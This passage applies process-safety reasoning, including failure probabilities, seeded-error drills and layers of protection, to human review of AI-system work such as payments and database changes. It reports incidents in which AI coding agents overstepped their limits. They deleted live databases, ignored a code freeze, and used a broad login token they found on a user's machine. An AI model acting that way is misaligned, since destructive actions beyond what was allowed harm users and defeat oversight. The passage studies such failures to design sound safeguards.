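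At a site with 20 operators and 130 credited alarms, testing every operator on every alarm would take 2,600 drills, or about 430 hours at ten minutes each. Bridges and Clark suggest testing a random sample of 131 combinations instead. The site passes with up to seven failures, or up to three if it allows for stress.

The limit of seven is sound for such a sample, because operators with a true failure rate of 10 per cent would pass about 4 per cent of the time. The limit of three is looser, because operators with a true failure rate of 5 per cent in drills, which doubles to 10 per cent under stress, would pass about 10 per cent of the time.

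Smaller samples can meet the same standard of proof, but they often fail good operators:

| Tests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 5% | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 5% | 32% |
| 61 | 2 | 5% | 41% |
| 131 | 7 | 4% | 67% |

A team that fails half as often as the limit allows would still miss the 29-test standard three times out of four. Repeating a failed test until the team passes does not solve this problem, because a bad team will also pass eventually.

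The sample of 131 covers all 130 alarms only if they are alike. If the site sorts them into ten groups of 13, each group needs 91 tests, for a total of 910. Most of the reduction in tests from sampling therefore depends on the team's judgement of which alarms are similar.

### The card replaced the alarm

Bridges and colleagues acknowledge that, because each drill began with a card, none tested whether operators would notice the alarm among everything else on the screen.

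If our tank operator misses 8 per cent of alarms and mishandles 3 per cent of those noticed, the response fails with a probability of 1 − 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.108. Card drills would measure only the 3 per cent mishandling rate. Staff at the three sites suggested using simulators to test detection and diagnosis as well, and adding surprise and stress to make the test more realistic.

The omission matters much more for AI review, because the hard part is finding the error. A payments clerk has to find the one wrong payment among a thousand, but then only has to click "reject". A card reading "this account number is wrong" would therefore test almost nothing.

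### Seeded errors

The matching drill is to put a known error into the clerk's ordinary work and see whether the clerk finds it. Airports already do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it because real threats are rare, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many of the projected images.

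A screener who spots the image learns immediately that it was a projection. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

A company could test the payments clerk in much the same way. Software would occasionally change the account number on a payment, record whether the clerk rejected it, and cancel the payment if the clerk didn't. The company would have to test the cancellation step first, or the drill could send real money to the wrong account.

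The seeded error should enter where the AI system's real errors arise. If the system writes a summary for the clerk, the summary should contain the wrong account number and the same confident statement that accompanies correct payments. If only the form contained the error, it would contradict the summary, and the mismatch would alert the clerk.

The company would need 174 seeds, 29 for each of six types of error. Spreading them over a year would raise the share of wrong payments from one in 1,000 to about one in 220. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the seeds may improve the review as well as measure it, but any improvement lasts only as long as the seeding does. If the company put all 174 into one week, about 15 per cent of that week's payments would be wrong, and the clerk's score would be weak evidence of how well the clerk reviews payments in the other 51 weeks.

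*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether inserted targets make people better at finding rare ones. It also tests whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the inserted ones, and whether it depends on the feedback. Both questions matter for the clerk. If practice on false account numbers helps only with false account numbers, the company has to seed every kind of error it wants the clerk to find.

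### Which errors to plant

Seeds can be easier or harder to find than real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate projected images because some look unrealistic, either because they have visual flaws or because nobody would pack the item that way. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding bombs.

Two recent studies of AI systems that review scientific papers show how much the detection rate depends on which errors are tested. The studies tested software, so their results don't measure how well human reviewers perform. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers, at several levels of severity. On average, almost every system detected more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the stronger systems found between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest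 errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

A tester can therefore get very different scores from the same reviewer by changing the mix of seeded errors, and the score is right only if that mix matches the errors the AI system really produces. Suppose our clerk misses 2 per cent of obvious errors and 40 per cent of subtle ones. If nine-tenths of the seeded errors are obvious, the clerk misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 5.8 per cent of them and passes. If half are subtle, the clerk misses 21 per cent and fails.

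Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He cautions that nobody knows how closely his planted errors match the distribution of errors in real papers.

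Human reviewers probably share this weakness, for example when the AI system fails to prepare a payment. The company could simulate this error in a drill by removing a payment that is due. But a clerk without a separate list of what the company owes will miss it, so the list would be more useful than the drill.

The best seeds are real errors that suppliers, auditors or later checks have exposed, which the company can put back into the queue with new names and amounts. Even these exclude errors that nobody has found. In the earlier formula for missed errors, M = w + (1 − w) × m, seeding measures m, the chance of missing an error of a known kind. Even a perfect score on the seeds doesn't reduce the uncertainty about w, the share of errors outside the specified checks.

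Litvak did not measure false positives, and a company that tests its clerks has to. A clerk who rejects every payment finds every seed.

### Does training make reviewers better?

The EU's AI Act will require trained overseers, but the evidence that training helps people detect AI errors is limited. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, but it does show that completing such a course is poor grounds for a low PFD.

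Experience alone may not correct overconfidence either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* stayed overconfident even after seeing the previous round's results, and a clerk who misses a wrong payment in ordinary work may not find out for months. With seeded errors, the software can reveal each miss the same day.

A company can also use seeds to test a course by training half its clerks, giving everyone the same seeds, and comparing how many errors each group misses and how many correct payments it rejects. If trained clerks find more errors but also reject more correct payments, the course may only have made them more suspicious. The groups also have to be large enough. If untrained clerks miss 20 of 100 seeds and trained clerks miss 12 of 100, chance could easily explain the difference.

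### Can a reviewer lose the skill?

Before the company bought its AI system, the clerk prepared payments by hand and learned which suppliers issued credit notes and which invoices tended to contain mistakes. A clerk who only approves the system's work gets less of that practice, and someone hired later may never get it. Clerks could then become worse at finding errors even though their training records are complete.

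A US rule guards against this by requiring power reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job.

PII's practice factor supports the same conclusion. Practicing once a year instead of twelve times multiplies the error rate by about 4.4. That figure was not designed for AI review, and a clerk's skill may fade at a quite different rate.

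A company can check whether its clerks are losing skill by having each one prepare a few payments every month without the AI system, and comparing results over time on payments of similar difficulty. This also helps the clerks retain some of the skill. Testing should start before the system is introduced, so that the company has a record of how good its clerks were beforehand.

### When the model changes

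Under management of change, a company reviews how a proposed change to equipment, procedures or staffing levels could affect safety, and then updates drawings, guides and training. For example, a faster pump shortens the operator's MART, so earlier drills no longer show that the response is quick enough. The nuclear regulation similarly requires operators to know about changes to the plant and its procedures.

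Replacing an AI model can have the same effect on a review, even if the new model is better. Suppose the old model makes 50 wrong payments a year, 45 of them obvious and 5 subtle. The new one makes only 10, because it has stopped making most of the obvious errors. The clerk still misses 2 per cent of obvious errors and 40 per cent of subtle ones:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors a year | 45 | 5 |
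| Subtle errors a year | 5 | 5 |
| Errors the clerk misses | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 | 0.1 + 2 = 2.1 |
| Chance of missing an error | 0.058 | 0.21 |

The company is safer because it sends fewer wrong payments than before, but the clerk's review no longer qualifies for a tenfold credit, even though the clerk has not changed. An analyst who combined the new error rate with the old PFD would expect 0.58 wrong payments a year, but the company would send nearly four times as many.

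Rerunning the old seeds would not reveal the problem, because nine-tenths of them are obvious errors that the new model seldom makes. The company needs examples of the new model's own errors. At ten a year, collecting 29 would take almost three years even if the company found every one, and the developer may well have replaced the model again by then. PII's five-year interval between audits would be far too long.

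The company can collect errors more quickly by using past invoices. If it knows the correct payments for three years of invoices, it can run the new model on all 150,000 and would expect about 30 errors. It can then seed these errors into the clerk's queue before relying on the new model.

Other changes can alter the result, such as a new approval screen, different instructions to the model or permission to use another data source. Plants usually exempt a like-for-like replacement from a full review, but a new version of a model doesn't qualify just because it has the same name. If the company uses a model over the internet, the supplier may change it without the clerk or the analyst knowing. The company then has to lock the version or get the supplier to promise notice of changes. Otherwise it can't tell which model its test results apply to.

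## How much credit would a worked case of AI review earn?

Suppose a company uses an AI system to write changes to its customer database, and an engineer approves each change before it runs. The figures are fictitious. The AI system writes 1,000 changes a year, and four of them would destroy customer data. Automated tests miss one destructive change in ten. The company will accept at most one loss of customer data every ten years, or 0.1 a year.

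The tests leave 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 destructive changes a year for the engineer to catch:

| Engineer's chance of missing one | Calculation | Losses a year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (tenfold credit) | 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.55 (high dependence) | 4 × 0.1 × 0.55 | 0.22 | No |
| 1 (no credit) | 4 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.4 | No |

The middle row applies THERP's equation for high dependence to an engineer who normally misses one error in ten. This case might describe someone who reads less closely because the tests have passed.

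The company can't tell from experience which row applies to it. A destructive change reaches the engineer on average once every two and a half years, among about 2,500 harmless ones. An engineer who approved everything unread would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding a loss for two years.

### Three ways to approve the same change

Suppose someone asks the AI system to merge duplicate customer accounts at a company with 480,000 accounts, about 1,200 of which are duplicates. The AI system's change treats any two customers with the same surname and postcode as one person, so it would delete 31,000 accounts. The tests pass because they use a test database of 50 made-up customers who all have different surnames.

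With approval from the AI system's summary, the engineer reads "removes duplicate accounts", sees that the tests passed, and approves the change.

In this case, the engineer has 15 minutes reserved for each change, and independent software flags any change that deletes data. Because the request was to delete accounts, even a correct change would be flagged, so the engineer has to find the faulty rule by reading the code. If the request had been to add a field for phone numbers, the flag would be strong evidence of an error.

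When the review includes a prediction and a trial, the engineer reads the original request and writes down the expected effect, about 1,200 fewer accounts, before seeing the change. The engineer then runs the change on a fresh copy of the database, and software compares the result with the prediction. The copy loses 31,000 accounts, so the engineer rejects the change. The company also adds destructive changes to the queue to measure how many the engineer misses.

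| Condition | Approval from the summary | Reserved time and a flag | Prediction and trial | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Not met | Met | Met | Hours spent on each change, compared with the hours a full check takes |
| Clear indication | Not met | Partly met | Met for damage that shows on the copy | Share of known destructive changes that cause a flag or a mismatch |
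| Explicit criteria and response | Not met | Partly met | Met | A written rule for rejecting a change |
| Independence from the AI system | Not met | Partly met | Met if the AI system controls neither the request nor the copy | A list of every document, account and tool the check relies on |
| Independence from the tests | Not met | Partly met | Met if the engineer predicts before seeing the test results | Miss rate on destructive changes that have passed the tests |
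| Power to stop the change | Met if unapproved changes cannot run | Met on the same condition | Met on the same condition | A harmless unapproved change that fails to run |
| Proof that people succeed | Not met | Not met | Met after enough seeded errors | At least 29 seeds in a row without a miss |
| Upkeep | Not met | Partly met | Met if the company retests after each new model | Audit records and dated test results |

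Approval based on the summary earns no credit. The company should expect 0.22 to 0.4 losses a year, depending on how much the engineer notices despite the summary.

The flag reduces losses, but probably not by a factor of ten. With the rates from the payment example (80 per cent of cases flagged, 90 per cent of those rejected), the PFD is 0.28 and the company loses data 0.112 times a year. If the engineer also catches half of the unflagged cases, the PFD falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the losses fall to 0.072 a year.

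That second figure meets the target, because the company needs the engineer to reduce losses only fourfold. LOPA still gives no credit for a PFD of 0.18, though an event tree could use the number if the company had measured it. The margin is small. If the AI system wrote six destructive changes a year instead of four, the losses would be 0.108, which misses the target.

Only the prediction and trial could be credited with a PFD of 0.1, and only for some kinds of damage. They would miss a change that overwrites phone numbers without altering the number of accounts, or one that causes a monthly job to delete records three weeks later. As with the clerk's specified checks, missed damage can make up no more than a tenth of the total if the PFD is to reach 0.1. The company can reduce that share by also comparing the contents of the records.

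The trial can also cause the loss it is meant to prevent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's report that a Claude Opus 5 coding agent reset a live database on 28 July. The agent was using Prisma, a database tool, to compare versions of the database's structure. It gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a disposable one, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that the older tool emptied the disposable "shadow" database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. A company that relies on trials therefore needs to run them from an account that cannot reach the live data.

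Running 1,000 trials a year at 45 minutes each would take 750 hours, compared with 250 hours for the 15-minute reviews. The company could run trials only on changes that affect stored data, but the rule that selects those changes would then be part of the layer. If the rule wrongly exempts one destructive change in ten, that error alone accounts for the layer's entire PFD of 0.1.

### If the same AI system wrote the tests

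The calculation also gives the tests a tenfold credit. That is hard to justify if the AI system wrote them after writing the change, because it may have made the same mistake in both. In the merging example, it might write a test that expects two customers with the same surname and postcode to be merged.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect with five language models in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They collected faulty programs that the models had written for short programming tasks, then had the models write tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as its own faulty code detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

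Both rates are far too low for a tenfold credit, but they probably understate how well a company's tests would do. Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the fault that was hardest to detect for each task. They also used mostly smaller models. The gap between the two rates matters more here than how high they are.

That gap gives a rough value for k, the share of cases in which the first failure causes the second. The miss rate rose from 0.75 to 0.86, so k = (0.86 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.44, close to THERP's one-half for high dependence. If k were the same at our company, tests that normally miss one destructive change in ten would miss 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about half. About two destructive changes a year would then reach the engineer, rather than 0.4. Even an engineer with a PFD of 0.1 would let through about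 0.2 a year, twice the target.

LOPA's own rule is stricter, because tests that miss half the errors earn nothing:

| Credit for the tests | Credit for the engineer | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Tenfold | 0.04 |
| None | Tenfold | 0.4 |
| None | None | 4 |

Common measures of test quality would not reveal the problem. One such measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run the faulty line and still expect the wrong answer. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, average line coverage was above 95 per cent for every model under both arrangements. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) found only weak correlations between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code.

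Working out the right answer seems to be hard for models in general. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites detected at most about 30 per cent of faults even when the models had inputs that triggered the fault and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.

AI-written tests can still be better than human-written ones. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared tests on 29 real bugs in Python programs. Tests from a model that had relevant project context detected 69 per cent of the bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2 per cent. The human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison may favour the model. Still, the result suggests that a company should worry less about whether an AI system wrote the tests than about what information the system had when it wrote them.

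The company could have a person, or a different model that never sees the change, write the tests from the original request. It would then measure how often the tests miss past destructive changes before claiming a miss rate of 0.1. If the AI system revises each change until the tests pass, and the company counted only the finished changes, the figure of four a year already reflects the tests, so the company can't credit them again.

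### What the team does when the engineer earns no credit

Suppose the tests keep their credit but the engineer gets none, so the expected losses are 0.4 a year. The LOPA team has to find at least another fourfold reduction, and in practice it looks for a layer that provides a tenfold reduction. As with an operator who responds too slowly, the team can test the review, redesign it, change the process or install a different layer.

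The team could redesign the response by replacing approval based on the summary with the prediction and trial. It could also lengthen the time available to respond by delaying the permanent damage. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a startup's live database at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted data through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface.

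Our company could likewise hide deleted accounts for 48 hours before erasing them, and sound an alarm if the number of accounts falls by more than 1 per cent. The alarm would sound for the faulty merge, which removes 6.5 per cent, but not for the correct one, which removes 0.25 per cent. Much like the operator at the petrol tank, an engineer on call would have an alarm with one meaning, a single response to make and plenty of time to make it. This response could earn the tenfold credit that the approval could not, if the company tests it and someone other than the approving engineer answers the alarm. The response also needs weekend cover, because a 48-hour period that starts at six on Friday evening ends before anyone returns on Monday.

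### Engineered safeguards and their software counterparts

The team can also choose protection that does not rely on anyone's attention. PII's list of engineered safeguards against human error includes several with fairly close counterparts in software:

| Safeguard in a plant | PII's PFD | Software counterpart | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive key, which comes free only when a valve is in the safe position | 0.01 | Permissions that prevent the AI system from deleting live data | A more powerful login within the AI system's reach |
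| Permissive, which keeps a valve shut until the pressure is right | 0.1 to 0.01 | A change that refuses to run unless the database is in the expected state | A test database and a live one in the same state |
| Spring-loaded valve, which closes when the worker lets go | Usually 0.1 | Staged release, which stops after the first few customers unless someone continues it | A script that continues it automatically |
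| Automatic system that compensates for the error | 0.1 to 0.001 | Automatic restoration from a tested backup | A backup stored with the live data |

The PFDs are for plant equipment, and a company can't reuse them for the software. Even for equipment, they depend on maintenance. Bridges and colleagues allow 0.01 for switches that confirm a valve's position, but only if the switches get maintenance that many plants do not carry out. They also warn that workers can tie a spring-loaded valve open. HSE's conditions for low-integrity instrumented functions apply to the software more easily than the PFDs do, especially control over who can change the software. If the AI system can edit its own permissions, those permissions are not a protection layer.

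**Restricted permissions.** Telling an agent not to make changes does not restrict its permissions. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. In the Railway case, the agent found a login token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. The agent had not been asked to delete anything, and used the token while trying to fix an unrelated problem.

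An engineer who approved submitted changes would not have seen that deletion, because the agent sent the command directly to Railway. The figure of four destructive changes a year in our example covers only changes that the AI system submits. The engineer's review can therefore earn credit only if the system's permissions are restricted, and those restrictions might also replace the review.

Our company can't forbid deletion, because merging accounts requires it. But the person who requests the merge could state a limit of 1,500 accounts, and the database could cancel any change that exceeds it. This would stop the faulty merge whether or not the engineer read the code. If tests showed that the limit missed no more than one in ten of the destructive changes that get past the automated tests, the company could expect at most 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 losses a year without crediting the engineer's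 review.

Madden argues that warnings do not work on agents, partly because the error message often includes the option that bypasses the warning. Prisma 8 therefore has no command for resetting the database. It also labels destructive steps, can block a deletion with no limiting condition, and will not run a change if the database is not at the version the change was written for.

Madden is describing his own company's product, and it leaves some gaps. When the tool updates a database directly, it lists the destructive steps, but an agent can still accept them. The version check should stop a change meant for an old test database from running on the live one, but it might not help if both are at the same version. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent with the live database's login from connecting directly and running any command.

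If the company uses a staged release and applies the merge to 1 per cent of customers first, the faulty rule can affect about 4,800 accounts before someone decides whether to continue. The company can claim credit only against losses larger than that. Staged release doesn't work for a change that affects every customer at once, such as removing a column from the customer table.

**Tested backups.** A backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the customer in the Railway case complained that one command could erase both the live data and the backups, which sat on the same storage volume. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another location. The customer could not count on the ordinary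 backups, so they were not an independent layer against this command.

Backups also need frequent testing. By HSE's formula for hidden faults, a backup that fails unnoticed once every five years on average has a PFD of 0.1 if the company tests restoring it once a year, and about 0.008 if it does so every month. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Grigorev, whose agent had deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, introduced daily restore tests, more backups in more places and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

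Even a working backup lacks whatever customers entered after the last copy, so the company has to decide how much missing data counts as a loss. Damage that nobody notices is harder to reverse. Railway's documentation describes daily backups kept for six days and weekly ones for a month. If our company discovered after ten days that a change had overwritten phone numbers, every daily copy would contain the damage, and the newest good weekly copy might be up to a week older than the change. Railway also advises customers to keep an exported copy, which they control and can test easily.

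Governments give similar advice. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Under the guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, organisations should expect unexpected behaviour and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature.

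### Keeping a reviewer who earns no credit

A review with a PFD of 0.18 earns no credit in LOPA, but it would still cut our company's losses from 0.4 to 0.072 a year. If each loss costs £500,000, the review saves about £164,000 a year. At £80 an hour, its 250 hours cost £20,000. This calculation excludes the slow queries, security weaknesses and misunderstood requests that the engineer may also find.

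The same engineer might earn credit against a different error. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* notes that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. If the AI system deletes a whole table when asked only to add a field, the flag is unambiguous and the rule for rejecting the change is simple. If test results supported this, the company could credit the engineer against that error but not against faulty merges.

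The company should record the engineer's review on the worksheet as a safeguard without credit. If someone later proposes removing the deletion limit because an engineer reads every change anyway, the worksheet would show calculated losses rising from 0.04 to 0.4 a year.
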